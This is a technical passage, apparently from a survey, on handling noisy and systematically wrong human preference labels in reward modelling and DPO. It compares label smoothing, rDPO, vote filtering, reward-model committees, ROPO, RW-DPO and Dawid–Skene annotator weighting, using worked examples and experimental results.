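Smoothing does less damage on such pairs, but it can still favour false answers. In the earlier illustration of Shapira and colleagues' result, one lopsided vote against the false answer outweighed nine close votes for it. Smoothing with ε at 0.2 turns the 55% support for the false answer on the nine pairs into 53%, and the 10% on the tenth into 26%. The log-odds then sum to 1.08 − 1.05, very slightly in favour of the false answers. Each pair keeps the same winner, but smoothing reverses the overall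 result because it weakens the clear vote more than the nine close ones.

### Choosing the flip rate

A developer can't determine ε from the labels alone. If 74% of the labels favor a response, that could mean 90% of people preferred it and a fifth of the labels were flipped, or that 74% preferred it and every label was accurate. To set ε, the developer needs gold questions, an outside estimate or some tuning procedure.

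Outside estimates of the error rate vary a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb of 5–20% for most real annotation, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20–40%. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model trained on preferences disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on unmodified pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset that researchers use as a clean baseline. These disagreement rates are not flip rates, because the models can also be wrong and some pairs are close in quality.

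Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out labels. This is sound when labels are flipped at random, even though the held-out labels also contain errors. A model with accuracy A on clean labels has accuracy ε + (1 − 2ε)A on labels flipped at rate ε, so the most accurate model on clean labels still scores highest. If annotators share the same errors, the procedure selects the ε that best reproduces those errors.

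Of the four values of ε tested on HH-RLHF (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), 0.1 worked best. That is well below the 25% disagreement in *RLTHF*, and it was also the smallest value tested, so a smaller one might have done better. A tuned ε is probably best understood as a setting that happens to help training rather than a measurement of how often annotators are wrong.

Mistakes about ε affect the two losses very differently. For the pair with a recorded share of 74% and a true flip rate of 0.2, rDPO gives a probability of 0.80 if the developer assumes a rate of 0.1, which is closer to the true 0.90 than the plain loss gets. Assuming 0.25 gives 0.98. Anything above 0.26 gives a probability greater than 1, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows for as long as training continues. The same problem can occur with clean labels. If annotators make no mistakes and 90% prefer one response, an assumed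 flip rate of only 0.1 gives a corrected probability of 1. With cDPO, overestimating ε only lowers the model's confidence. At an assumed rate of 0.4, the probability is 0.55, so the model still prefers the right response.

It is therefore sensible to set ε for rDPO below the best estimate. The exact-likelihood loss is minimized at the same margin, and the margin grows without bound in the same cases. But its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so an overestimate should matter less in a short training run.

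Huang and colleagues instead ask how much smoothing gives the best update from a single label. With no smoothing, the update is right on average but depends on which annotator answered. With ε at 0.5, the update is the same whoever answered, because it ignores the label. The best ε depends on how divided people are about the pair. If a share p prefers the first response, the best ε is 2p − 2p² under squared-distance error, and the smaller of p and 1 − p under a stricter measure that counts only exact matches. For a pair on which 90% agree, those values are 0.18 and 0.10. For an evenly divided pair, both are 0.5.

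One constant therefore can't be right for every pair. The analysis covers single labels, and the paper says it is hard to extend to larger batches. Larger batches probably need less smoothing, because averaging over many pairs already reduces the chance variation but not the bias. The paper also treats the annotators' overall preference as the target, so it does not help when that preference is for a false answer.

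Huang and colleagues turned the result into a training method. It groups pairs by the model's confidence and sets ε for each group to the fraction of labels that contradict the model. GPT-4 and a reward model both rated answers from language models trained this way, with 7 and 15 billion parameters, above those from ordinary DPO with a fixed ε. But if a model has learned from its annotators to favour a false answer, the labels will rarely contradict it, and the method will apply little smoothing where the annotators' shared error is strongest. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair, and other methods estimate a separate error rate for each annotator.

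### The first experiments with rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss in 2024 on models that are now very old. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, scoring positive reviews close to 1. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and trained on 10,000 of them, with 40% of the labels randomly reversed. They also trained a separate reward model with each loss and used it in reinforcement learning.

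| Training labels and loss | Mean reward, DPO | Mean reward, separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, rDPO loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best in both settings. The paper concludes that smoothing doesn't mitigate the noise, but this is true only for DPO. For the reward model, smoothing raised the result from 0.78 to 0.87. Even for DPO, the comparison depends on when training stops, since the plain loss scored 0.72 after 400 steps, below smoothing's 0.82.

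The experiment was close to ideal for rDPO because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and the task was so easy that 10,000 pairs were enough despite the heavy noise. The experiment measured the average reward of generated text, not ranking accuracy.

The second experiment used HH-RLHF with no added label flips. The researchers measured how much each loss improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4, the improvement was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large, but the gaps were smaller. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 by tuning rDPO and used the same value for cDPO without tuning it separately.

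### Newer tests with added flips

Later studies have repeated the comparison with both losses given the true flip rate. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in a summarisation dataset and in HH-RLHF, then trained Llama 2 on each version. GPT-5.1 compared the results with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. Across the six conditions, rDPO won 41–54% of the comparisons and lost 11–19%, with the rest tied. cDPO won 11–19% and lost 22–39%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured win rates against a model trained on clean labels. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 30%, plain DPO scored 40.7%, rDPO 45.3% and cDPO 36.8%. If parity is 50%, rDPO recovered about half of the win rate that plain DPO lost to the flipped labels.

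The ordering is therefore consistent when the errors are random and the rate is known. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a less favourable test. It randomly reversed up to 30% of about 27,000 training labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose the safer of two responses. The baselines used the settings recommended in their original papers, so ε probably didn't change as more labels were flipped. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen one. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that a safety classifier, MD-Judge, flagged.

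| Labels flipped | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: cDPO | Win rate: rDPO | Unsafe rate: DPO | Unsafe rate: cDPO | Unsafe rate: rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 57.1% | 60.3% | 57.8% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 65.7% |

These figures are for Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The gains in win rate are small. rDPO leads DPO by at most 2.3 points, and with about 3,000 test pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of nearly two points. The lead is also largest with no added flips, whereas a loss that corrects for flips should help more as they become more common. The unsafe rate fits the theory somewhat better, since rDPO has no advantage with no added flips and a five-point advantage at 20%. But rDPO's responses were less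 safe than DPO's at 0% and 10% according to a second safety classifier.

Three larger models trained without added label flips gained far more. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rDPO raised the win rate from 69.2% to 82.1% and cut the unsafe rate from 26.6% to 6.6%, while cDPO made both worse. The original labels may contain many random errors, or rDPO may have changed the model more during training. On a pair where the model is undecided, the average gradient under rDPO is 1/(1 − 2ε) times that of the plain loss, and under cDPO it is 1 − 2ε times. All the methods used the same learning rate and trained for one epoch, so the larger gradients may explain rDPO's gains.

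It's hard to say how much of the benefit this accounts for. Adam, the optimizer Qu and colleagues used, rescales updates and would cancel most of the difference at the start of training, but less of it later, when plain DPO's push fades and rDPO's doesn't. A plain DPO run with a higher learning rate or more steps would be a useful control. Dr.DPO, another method in the CompassDPO comparison, limits the influence of high-loss pairs and has no flip rate in its formula. Its win rate on Pythia was 57.4% with no added flips and 52.9% with 30% added flips, well ahead of rDPO in both cases.

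The tests also do not directly measure truth. A refusal can count as the safer response even if it contains no correct information, and Liu, Yang and colleagues found that all the trained models they checked refused many harmless requests. On the HH-RLHF prompts, Qu and colleagues' judge considered accuracy only alongside helpfulness, relevance, clarity and harmlessness. In every experiment with added flips, the researchers reversed randomly chosen pairs, so none of these experiments reproduces a pool of annotators who share a false belief.

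There is less evidence on reward models themselves. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) split numerical ratings at their mean to create binary labels, then trained reward models on those labels with simulated flips. It included forward correction, the classification literature's name for the exact-likelihood approach, and measured how closely the models' outputs matched held-out data. Compared with the uncorrected loss, forward correction lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.117 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The mean absolute error fell by more, from 0.273 to 0.113 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Both measures can improve through better calibration, which the theory predicts, without any change in how the model orders pairs.

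## Removing or reversing suspect pairs

Disagreement filtering examines pairs individually, unlike corrected losses, which treat every pair alike and so never identify which labels are wrong. A developer finds the pairs on which annotators, or models used in their place, disagree, and then removes those pairs or reverses their labels. Newer methods make a similar decision during training by giving each pair its own weight. Both approaches miss a false label if nothing contradicts it, so it goes into training unchanged.

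### Filtering by vote

The developer collects several independent votes on each pair, ideally an odd number so that there is always a majority. The developer then sets a threshold, such as four votes out of five. Pairs that reach the threshold get the majority's choice as their label, and the developer drops the others or sends them to an expert. Finally, the developer compares how many pairs remain in each topic, because a filter removes far more from difficult topics than from easy ones.

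The table shows the effect of three thresholds on two kinds of pair. In the first kind, each of five annotators independently picks the true answer with probability 0.8. In the second, the false answer is more convincing, so the probability is 0.4.

| Votes required | Pairs kept (0.8) | Wrong labels among them (0.8) | Pairs kept (0.4) | Wrong labels among them (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
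| At least four of five | 74% | 0.9% | 42% | 79% |
| All five | 33% | 0.1% | 9% | 88% |

When annotators are usually right, a stricter threshold gives cleaner labels but less data. Requiring four votes out of five looks like a good compromise, since it keeps three quarters of the pairs and under 1% of their labels are wrong. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which filtered chatbot users by how attentive they seemed, found that the best threshold depends on the setting and that a strict one can leave too little data for DPO.

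The votes are also expensive. With a budget of 10,000 labels and annotators who are right 80% of the time, a developer can label 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. A unanimity rule would keep about 660 of the 2,000. By Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate, 10,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.2 are worth about 3,600 clean pairs under the rDPO loss. If the errors are random, buying extra votes just to filter is probably a poor use of money. Filtering makes more sense when the votes already exist.

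Some other filters exclude data with weak or inconsistent preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where the annotator had called one response "much better", because weaker preferences were less consistent when people judged the same pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding annotators who contradict themselves, questions on which most annotators contradict themselves, and answers that change with the framing of the question. A milder option is to keep this data but give it less weight. These rules catch careless or undecided annotators but miss those who firmly hold false beliefs.

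The check by topic matters because annotators disagree more often on hard questions. Suppose half of a dataset is trivia, which annotators label correctly 95% of the time, and half is medicine, which they label correctly 60% of the time. A unanimity rule keeps 77% of the trivia pairs and 9% of the medical pairs, so medicine shrinks from half of the data to about a tenth. The rule would also keep 9% of the medical pairs if annotators were right only 40% of the time, so the developer again needs gold questions to tell whether the remaining labels are right.

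By contrast, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only the prompts on which four vision-language models disagree, because these are often the most informative, and then builds new preference pairs for them. This is a good argument for giving disputed pairs to an expert instead of deleting them.

### When most annotators choose the false answer

The right-hand half of the table shows how this fails when each annotator picks the true answer with probability 0.4. The majority label is then wrong on 68% of pairs, compared with 60% for a single label, and 88% of unanimous labels are wrong. Each extra vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds of a wrong label by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the pairs with the strongest agreement are the worst ones to keep.

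In a mixed dataset, filtering can lower the overall error rate while making the labels on hard pairs worse. The shared-error pool from the audit example had 200 easy pairs and 50 hard ones. Keeping only unanimous pairs leaves about 171 of the 250 and reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to just under 10%. But a fifth of the single labels on the 50 hard pairs were right, while almost all of the 16 or so hard pairs that survive the filter favour the false answer.

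Filtering also affects how confident a reward model becomes, because the model learns from many similar pairs at once. With single labels on the hard pairs, the best-fitting margin in favour of the false answer is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With unanimous labels it is five times as large, about 6.9, because the filter has removed the minority votes that would have kept it smaller.

### Reward models as extra voters

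To get more votes on an existing dataset, developers have to pay for them or use models. They usually have one or more reward models score both responses, and treat a label as suspect when the models rank the rejected response higher. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this with an independent reward model and found suspect labels in several public DPO datasets. A set of code pairs had fewer, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to see.

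In January 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues published an early test of this idea on reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models preferred the rejected response even after training on the opposite label.

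The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margin, 54.4% of the pairs with margins near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margin. In many of the pairs near zero, neither response was clearly better. In one, both responses to a request for a running routine just asked the user for more detail.

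Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by average margin, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. On the validation set, the models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six did better than guessing, though the tenth with the highest margins did not produce the best model.

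Reversing the labels in the lowest 20% of pairs made them useful for training. Label smoothing also reduced the harm from the lowest 10%, but it did almost nothing for pairs with margins near zero. The researchers also tried an adaptive margin, which changes the loss to −log σ(u − m), where m is the pair's average margin across the ten models. The reward model then has to separate the two responses by more when the preference is clear. This helped with almost all kinds of data.

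On the full dataset, the ordinary reward model and the one with only an adaptive margin did best on the original validation labels, peaking after about 4,500 training steps and then declining. The models trained with reversed or smoothed labels were steadier on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the annotators. A developer who used only the annotators' labels would therefore have rejected the cleaned data. When the reward models were used in reinforcement learning, the remedies clearly improved responses to harmful prompts but made less difference to helpfulness, according to GPT-4's judgments on 100 prompts of each type.

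None of these tests measured factual accuracy. The ten voting models also weren't independent, because they all learned from the same labels, including any errors that most annotators shared. A negative average margin shows that a label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data, which is good evidence of a careless click. But if most annotators believe that antibiotics cure colds, the correct labels go against the pattern.

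### A committee of outside models

Reward models trained on other data don't have this particular problem. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) chose eight high-scoring models from RewardBench, a public benchmark of reward models, and counted how many agreed with each label in HH-RLHF. All eight agreed with the label on 37.1% of pairs, four to seven on 37.2%, one to three on 18.7%, and none on 7.1%. In one pair where all eight disagreed with the label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response suggested a bed, a pillow and toys, but the annotator preferred the other, which advised talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs.

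The researchers had three annotators re-examine 40 pairs from each group to learn why labels and models disagreed. The annotators could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they had to explain their choices. Of the original labels that no model agreed with and most of these annotators rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. The others involved differences of taste or two bad responses. When both responses were bad, misinformation or irrelevance was the reason 36% of the time. Neither label is right for a pair of false answers, and Yeh and colleagues recommend that annotation interfaces offer "both are bad" as an option.

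Their cleaning method, source-aware cleaning, uses a different rule for each cause:

- It reverses the label when all eight models dispute it, since most of these cases look like mistakes.
- It removes pairs from the harmlessness part of the dataset when only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses are often bad. Judging by the published proportions, this is about 8% of the whole dataset.
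- It keeps everything else, including pairs on which people disagree as a matter of taste.

GPT-4o judged 100 comparisons between Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on the cleaned data and the same model trained on the original data. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of them. Preference accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but the paper appears to score each model on its own version of the test set. Reversing or removing labels that conflict with reward models' predictions makes a test set easier for any similar model, so the 11-point gain may be weak evidence that cleaning improved the training data.

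A more useful comparison is with eight models trained on HH-RLHF itself, as in the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments. Cleaning with those models worked much less well than source-aware cleaning. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the risk that such models overfit the errors in their own training data, but the rules also differed, because that baseline changed a fixed 10% of the labels. The 64% figure excludes disputed pairs where the annotators did not side with the models, so reversing the whole group must also have reversed some labels that were fine.

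### Teaching the filter with verified labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest project of this kind and the most informative about where the benefit comes from. The team collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. They started with a smaller set that people checked under a strict protocol. Annotators could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves, and they had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts.

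The team trained one reward model, called the gold reward model, on these human-verified pairs alone. They trained another, the best reward model, on labels that language models produced after seeing similar human-verified examples. The filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best model or a group of language model judges. The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs.

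People then judged random samples of the kept and reversed pairs, and did the same for filters built from older Skywork reward models.

| Models used as the filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
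| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Adding a second older model didn't help, presumably because the two made many of the same mistakes. With the older models, about four in ten reversals replaced a label that people agreed with. Human-verified training data made a much bigger difference than an extra model. Even so, an 8% error rate across the 14 million discarded pairs would mean about 1.1 million bad reversals.

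A separate experiment compared human-guided filtering with filtering by models alone over eight rounds of data collection. The scores are averages across reward model benchmarks.

| Round | No filter | Human-guided filter | Human-guided filter plus reversed pairs | Models only | Models only plus reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
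| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, the reversed pairs added four points by the last round. Without it, they added 0.3 points, after lowering the score in most earlier rounds. Reversing labels is worthwhile only if most of the labels the filter flags are wrong.

The benefit of human filtering also depends on how annotators check the pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in ordinary preference labelling, their filtering raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 when they used the full protocol with search engines and other tools. Each condition used a different group of pairs, and a control run found differences of up to 0.6 points between the groups, so the 0.4 could be noise. This is some of the best evidence that a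 second untrained opinion adds little compared with a researched one.

The project also measured correctness, which is rare. On the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, the final 8B model scored 84.6%, and a version also trained on reversed pairs scored 87.9%. On the correctness benchmarks that Frick and colleagues assembled, adding the reversed pairs raised the score from 83.4% to 87.2%. An older Skywork model built on the same Llama model scored 69.9% for factuality. These gains are promising, but they may come partly from the larger amount of data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the size and richness of the dataset explain the better factuality score.

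### ROPO and the decision to discard

A filter can also run inside the training loop. *ROPO* gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the number of pairs to keep, and looks for the weights and model parameters that minimize the total loss. The best solution gives weight 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest. In the main experiments, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, trains on the others and then repeats the selection.

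High loss is a poor guide under ordinary DPO. In a test on summaries with artificially reversed labels, reversed pairs made up about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss. ROPO changes the loss to separate them better. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

−log σ(u) + α σ(−u)

with α set to 14 in most experiments. The push on the margin is then strongest when the model is undecided. At a margin of −2 it falls to about 0.6 of its maximum, and at −5 to about 0.3, whereas the push of the plain loss keeps growing as the model disagrees more with the label. With this loss, reversed pairs made up 60% of the discarded fifth. The other 40% had their original labels.

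In ROPO's own experiments, Mistral-7B trained with the method on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels reversed reached a win rate of 87.7%, compared with 82.7% for plain DPO, 83.2% for rDPO and 58.9% for cDPO. The paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but in its ablation under this 40% condition, the new loss alone raised the win rate by 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. On the summary dataset, ROPO led DPO by 16 to 22 points even without added label flips, so much of its advantage there probably has little to do with reversed labels.

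The added term, σ(−u), is one of the symmetric losses discussed earlier, so randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't change its minimum. But that minimum gives all the probability to whichever response most people prefer. The log term softens this. If 60% of annotators choose the false answer, the plain loss fits a probability of 0.60 for it, and the full ROPO loss with α = 14 fits 0.885. Keeping only the pairs on which five annotators agree gives almost the same result, but requires extra votes.

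### RW-DPO and the decision to reverse

ROPO can discard a pair but can't use the opposite label. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO), from October 2026, can do both. It assumes that each label reports the true preference with its own probability w, and otherwise reports the opposite:

P(recorded label) = w σ(u) + (1 − w) σ(−u)

This is the exact-likelihood formula with the single value 1 − ε replaced by a separate weight w for each pair. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half gives the pair no effect, and a weight of 0 trains the model on the reversed label. With one free weight per pair, the model could fit almost any data, so the method penalizes moving a weight away from 1. The penalty rises at first and then levels off, so the method can reverse a pair if the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough.

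Training begins with plain DPO, then alternates between updating the pair weights and updating the model. A pair keeps its full weight if the model ranks its two responses in the labelled order, or reverses them by only a small margin. The cut-off for a small margin depends on how widely the margins are spread, because margins grow during training and a fixed cut-off would flag more and more pairs.

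The paper also proves a limit on what any such method can do. Suppose the true margin d is known, and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not. With one label, the lowest possible rate of error in deciding which is

1/(1 + e^|d|)

Flipped labels are hard to identify because people sometimes really do prefer the less popular response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens 27% of the time at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 0.7% at 5. With a flip rate of 0.2, a label that contradicts a true margin of 1 has about a 40% chance of having been flipped, and one that contradicts a margin of 2 has about a 65% chance. To find every flip in a large dataset, the margins must be at least about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs that is roughly 10, where only about one person in 20,000 would choose the less popular response. Few real preferences are that lopsided, so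 the practical alternative is to collect more labels per pair or use an outside source.

The language-model experiment used about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model compared the responses with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means parity. The researchers also measured preference accuracy on clean held-out pairs.

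| Labels flipped | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: rDPO | Win rate: RW-DPO | Preference accuracy: DPO | Preference accuracy: rDPO | Preference accuracy: RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | not run | 52.8% | 66.7% | not run | 65.1% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% | 65.3% | 64.3% | 61.2% |

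RW-DPO's win rate holds up as the labels get worse, and it beats DPO trained on clean labels. But it ranks held-out pairs less accurately than plain DPO at every flip rate, with a four-point gap at 30%. At that flip rate, cDPO had the worst win rate (29.9%) but the best preference accuracy (66.9%). Judging these methods as reward models therefore leads to the opposite conclusion from judging them by the quality of their responses.

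Finding wrong labels also probably doesn't explain the higher win rate. PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, had almost the same average win rate as RW-DPO (54.0% against 54.1%), but the pairs it corrected were no more likely to have been flipped than pairs chosen at random. RW-DPO targeted flipped pairs better, but it found only about 30% of them, and 50% to 76% of the pairs it flagged had not been flipped.

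Reversing the flagged labels would do harm because most of the flags were wrong. At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO flagged 15% of pairs, and 40% of those were flips. Dropping the flagged pairs would lower the error rate from 20% to about 16%, while reversing them would raise it to about 23%. The language-model results don't test reversal, because the researchers chose settings for this experiment that only lower the weights, and never below about 0.54. In simulations where flips occurred only on very clear preferences, about 91% of the flags were right.

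### When the model shares the annotators' belief

Suppose the model already scores the amoxicillin answer two points higher than the correct one, and ten labels on similar pairs favour the amoxicillin answer by seven to three. Under the plain loss, each of the three correct labels pushes the margin down with a force of 0.88, while each of the seven false ones pushes it up with a force of only 0.12. The total downward push is larger, so the margin shrinks towards 0.85, and the model still ranks the wrong answer first but with less confidence.

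Methods that distrust contradicted labels make the false margin grow instead of shrink. If RW-DPO lowers the weight of the three correct labels to 0.54, each pushes with a force of only about 0.02, and the false margin grows. It also grows under the ROPO loss, even before any filtering, and filtering then removes the correct labels first because they have the highest losses. A committee of reward models with the same belief would reverse the three correct labels, so all ten labels would be false instead of seven.

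The RW-DPO paper describes this case geometrically. If annotators' errors fall exactly where the true preference and some false rule disagree, plain DPO moves towards the false rule, and RW-DPO stays near it. Only the penalty makes the method favour the given labels over their reverse, because the likelihood is unchanged if every label is reversed and every weight w becomes 1 − w.

Its simulations include a milder version, in which flips are more common when an irrelevant feature is present, much as annotators might favour a confident tone. The error is the angle between the learned preference and the true one, which determines how the model ranks responses. At a flip rate of 10%, RW-DPO reduced the error from 0.277 to 0.242, compared with 0.153 for training on clean labels. At 30%, the error fell only from 0.645 to 0.625, and at 40% RW-DPO didn't help. The researchers also tuned every method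 on clean validation labels, which a developer with a biased pool of annotators wouldn't have.

A model can correct an error that annotators share only if it has learned something they don't know. Language models are trained on medical texts as well as preference labels, so an outside model may well have learned that antibiotics don't cure colds. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they have such knowledge. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), replacing one language-model judge with others reversed only 1.2% of the preference pairs, which shows that the labels are stable but not that they are legally correct. Models also often have common origins. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

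A developer can test the filter directly by running it on gold questions that the regular annotators have labelled and measuring what share of the labels it disputes are wrong. Dropping the disputed pairs lowers the error rate if this share is higher than the error rate of the labels as a whole, while reversing them lowers it only if the share is above one half. The share should be measured separately for each topic, since a filter might work well on arithmetic and badly on medicine. With 250 gold pairs and a filter that disputes 15% of labels, only about 38 labels are disputed, and the margin of error on the share is about 16 points. A developer who measures 55% would therefore do better to drop the pairs or have an expert check them than to reverse them.

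## Weighting annotators by their agreement with one another

Filtering treats each pair separately, but an annotator who clicks at random does so on every pair she sees. A developer who knows who gave each label can detect this and give her choices less weight. Weighting can even correct the label on a pair that most annotators got wrong.

Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses response A, and two annotators who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 when A is the better response and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 when B is. If A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, the votes make the probability that A is better 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, although the majority chose B.

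A weighted vote gives the same result if an annotator with accuracy a has weight log(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 at 0.6, so one annotator with accuracy 0.9 can outvote five with accuracy 0.6. If the weights were proportional to accuracy, B would still win, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the labels alone. Their example was patient records, which contain recording errors and often no confirmed answer to check against. For preference pairs, the procedure has four steps:

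1. Guess the true label of every pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often her labels match the guesses.
3. Use the scores to recalculate how probable each label is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A label that is 70% probable counts as 70% right when scoring the annotators who chose it.

The table shows this procedure applied to the three annotators above, using expected counts from a large dataset in which all three judge every pair. The last column is the estimated probability that the two weaker annotators are right when they outvote the best one.

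| Round | Accuracy of the best annotator | Accuracy of each of the others | Probability that the two are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The weaker annotators look good at first because their votes helped form the majority. The labels begin to favour the best annotator in round 6, and the estimates need well over a hundred more rounds to approach their final values. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". The final labels are right on 90% of pairs, compared with 79% for a majority vote, although in this small pool they simply match the best annotator's labels every time.

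The procedure works because accurate annotators agree with others more often. If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best one agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. Three annotators give three agreement rates, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies, whereas two annotators give only one rate, which is not enough to solve for two. The three rates also fit a second solution, in which the accuracies are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and every true label is reversed. Starting from the majority vote selects the first solution, so the method depends on the majority usually being right. Where most annotators share a false belief, it lowers the weight of the few who label correctly.

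The full Dawid–Skene model replaces each annotator's single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often she records each label for each true label. The matrix can represent an annotator who favours the response on the left, or who calls a pair a tie whenever she is unsure.

### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method infers a label for each pair, which a developer can then use to train a reward model. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the two steps in a method called Crowd-BT. It gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that she reports the true preference, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model:

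P(recorded choice) = ησ(u) + (1 − η)σ(−u)

η works like RW-DPO's pair weights. A value of 1 gives the ordinary model, one half removes the annotator's influence, and 0 reverses her labels. Chen and colleagues use this range to separate spammers, who guess, from malicious or badly informed annotators, who are usually wrong.

If every annotator has the same η, the formula becomes the one the exact-likelihood loss is based on, with a single flip rate ε = 1 − η. Crowd-BT therefore extends that loss by giving each annotator a separate flip rate, whereas RW-DPO gives one to each pair. An annotator's flip rate is easier to estimate than a pair's because all of her labels can be used, while most pairs have only one label.

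Crowd-BT can estimate an annotator's reliability by comparing their choices with scores learned from everyone else's choices on related pairs, so it doesn't need several people to label the same pair. This suits preference data, but it makes the reliability estimates depend partly on the model being trained.

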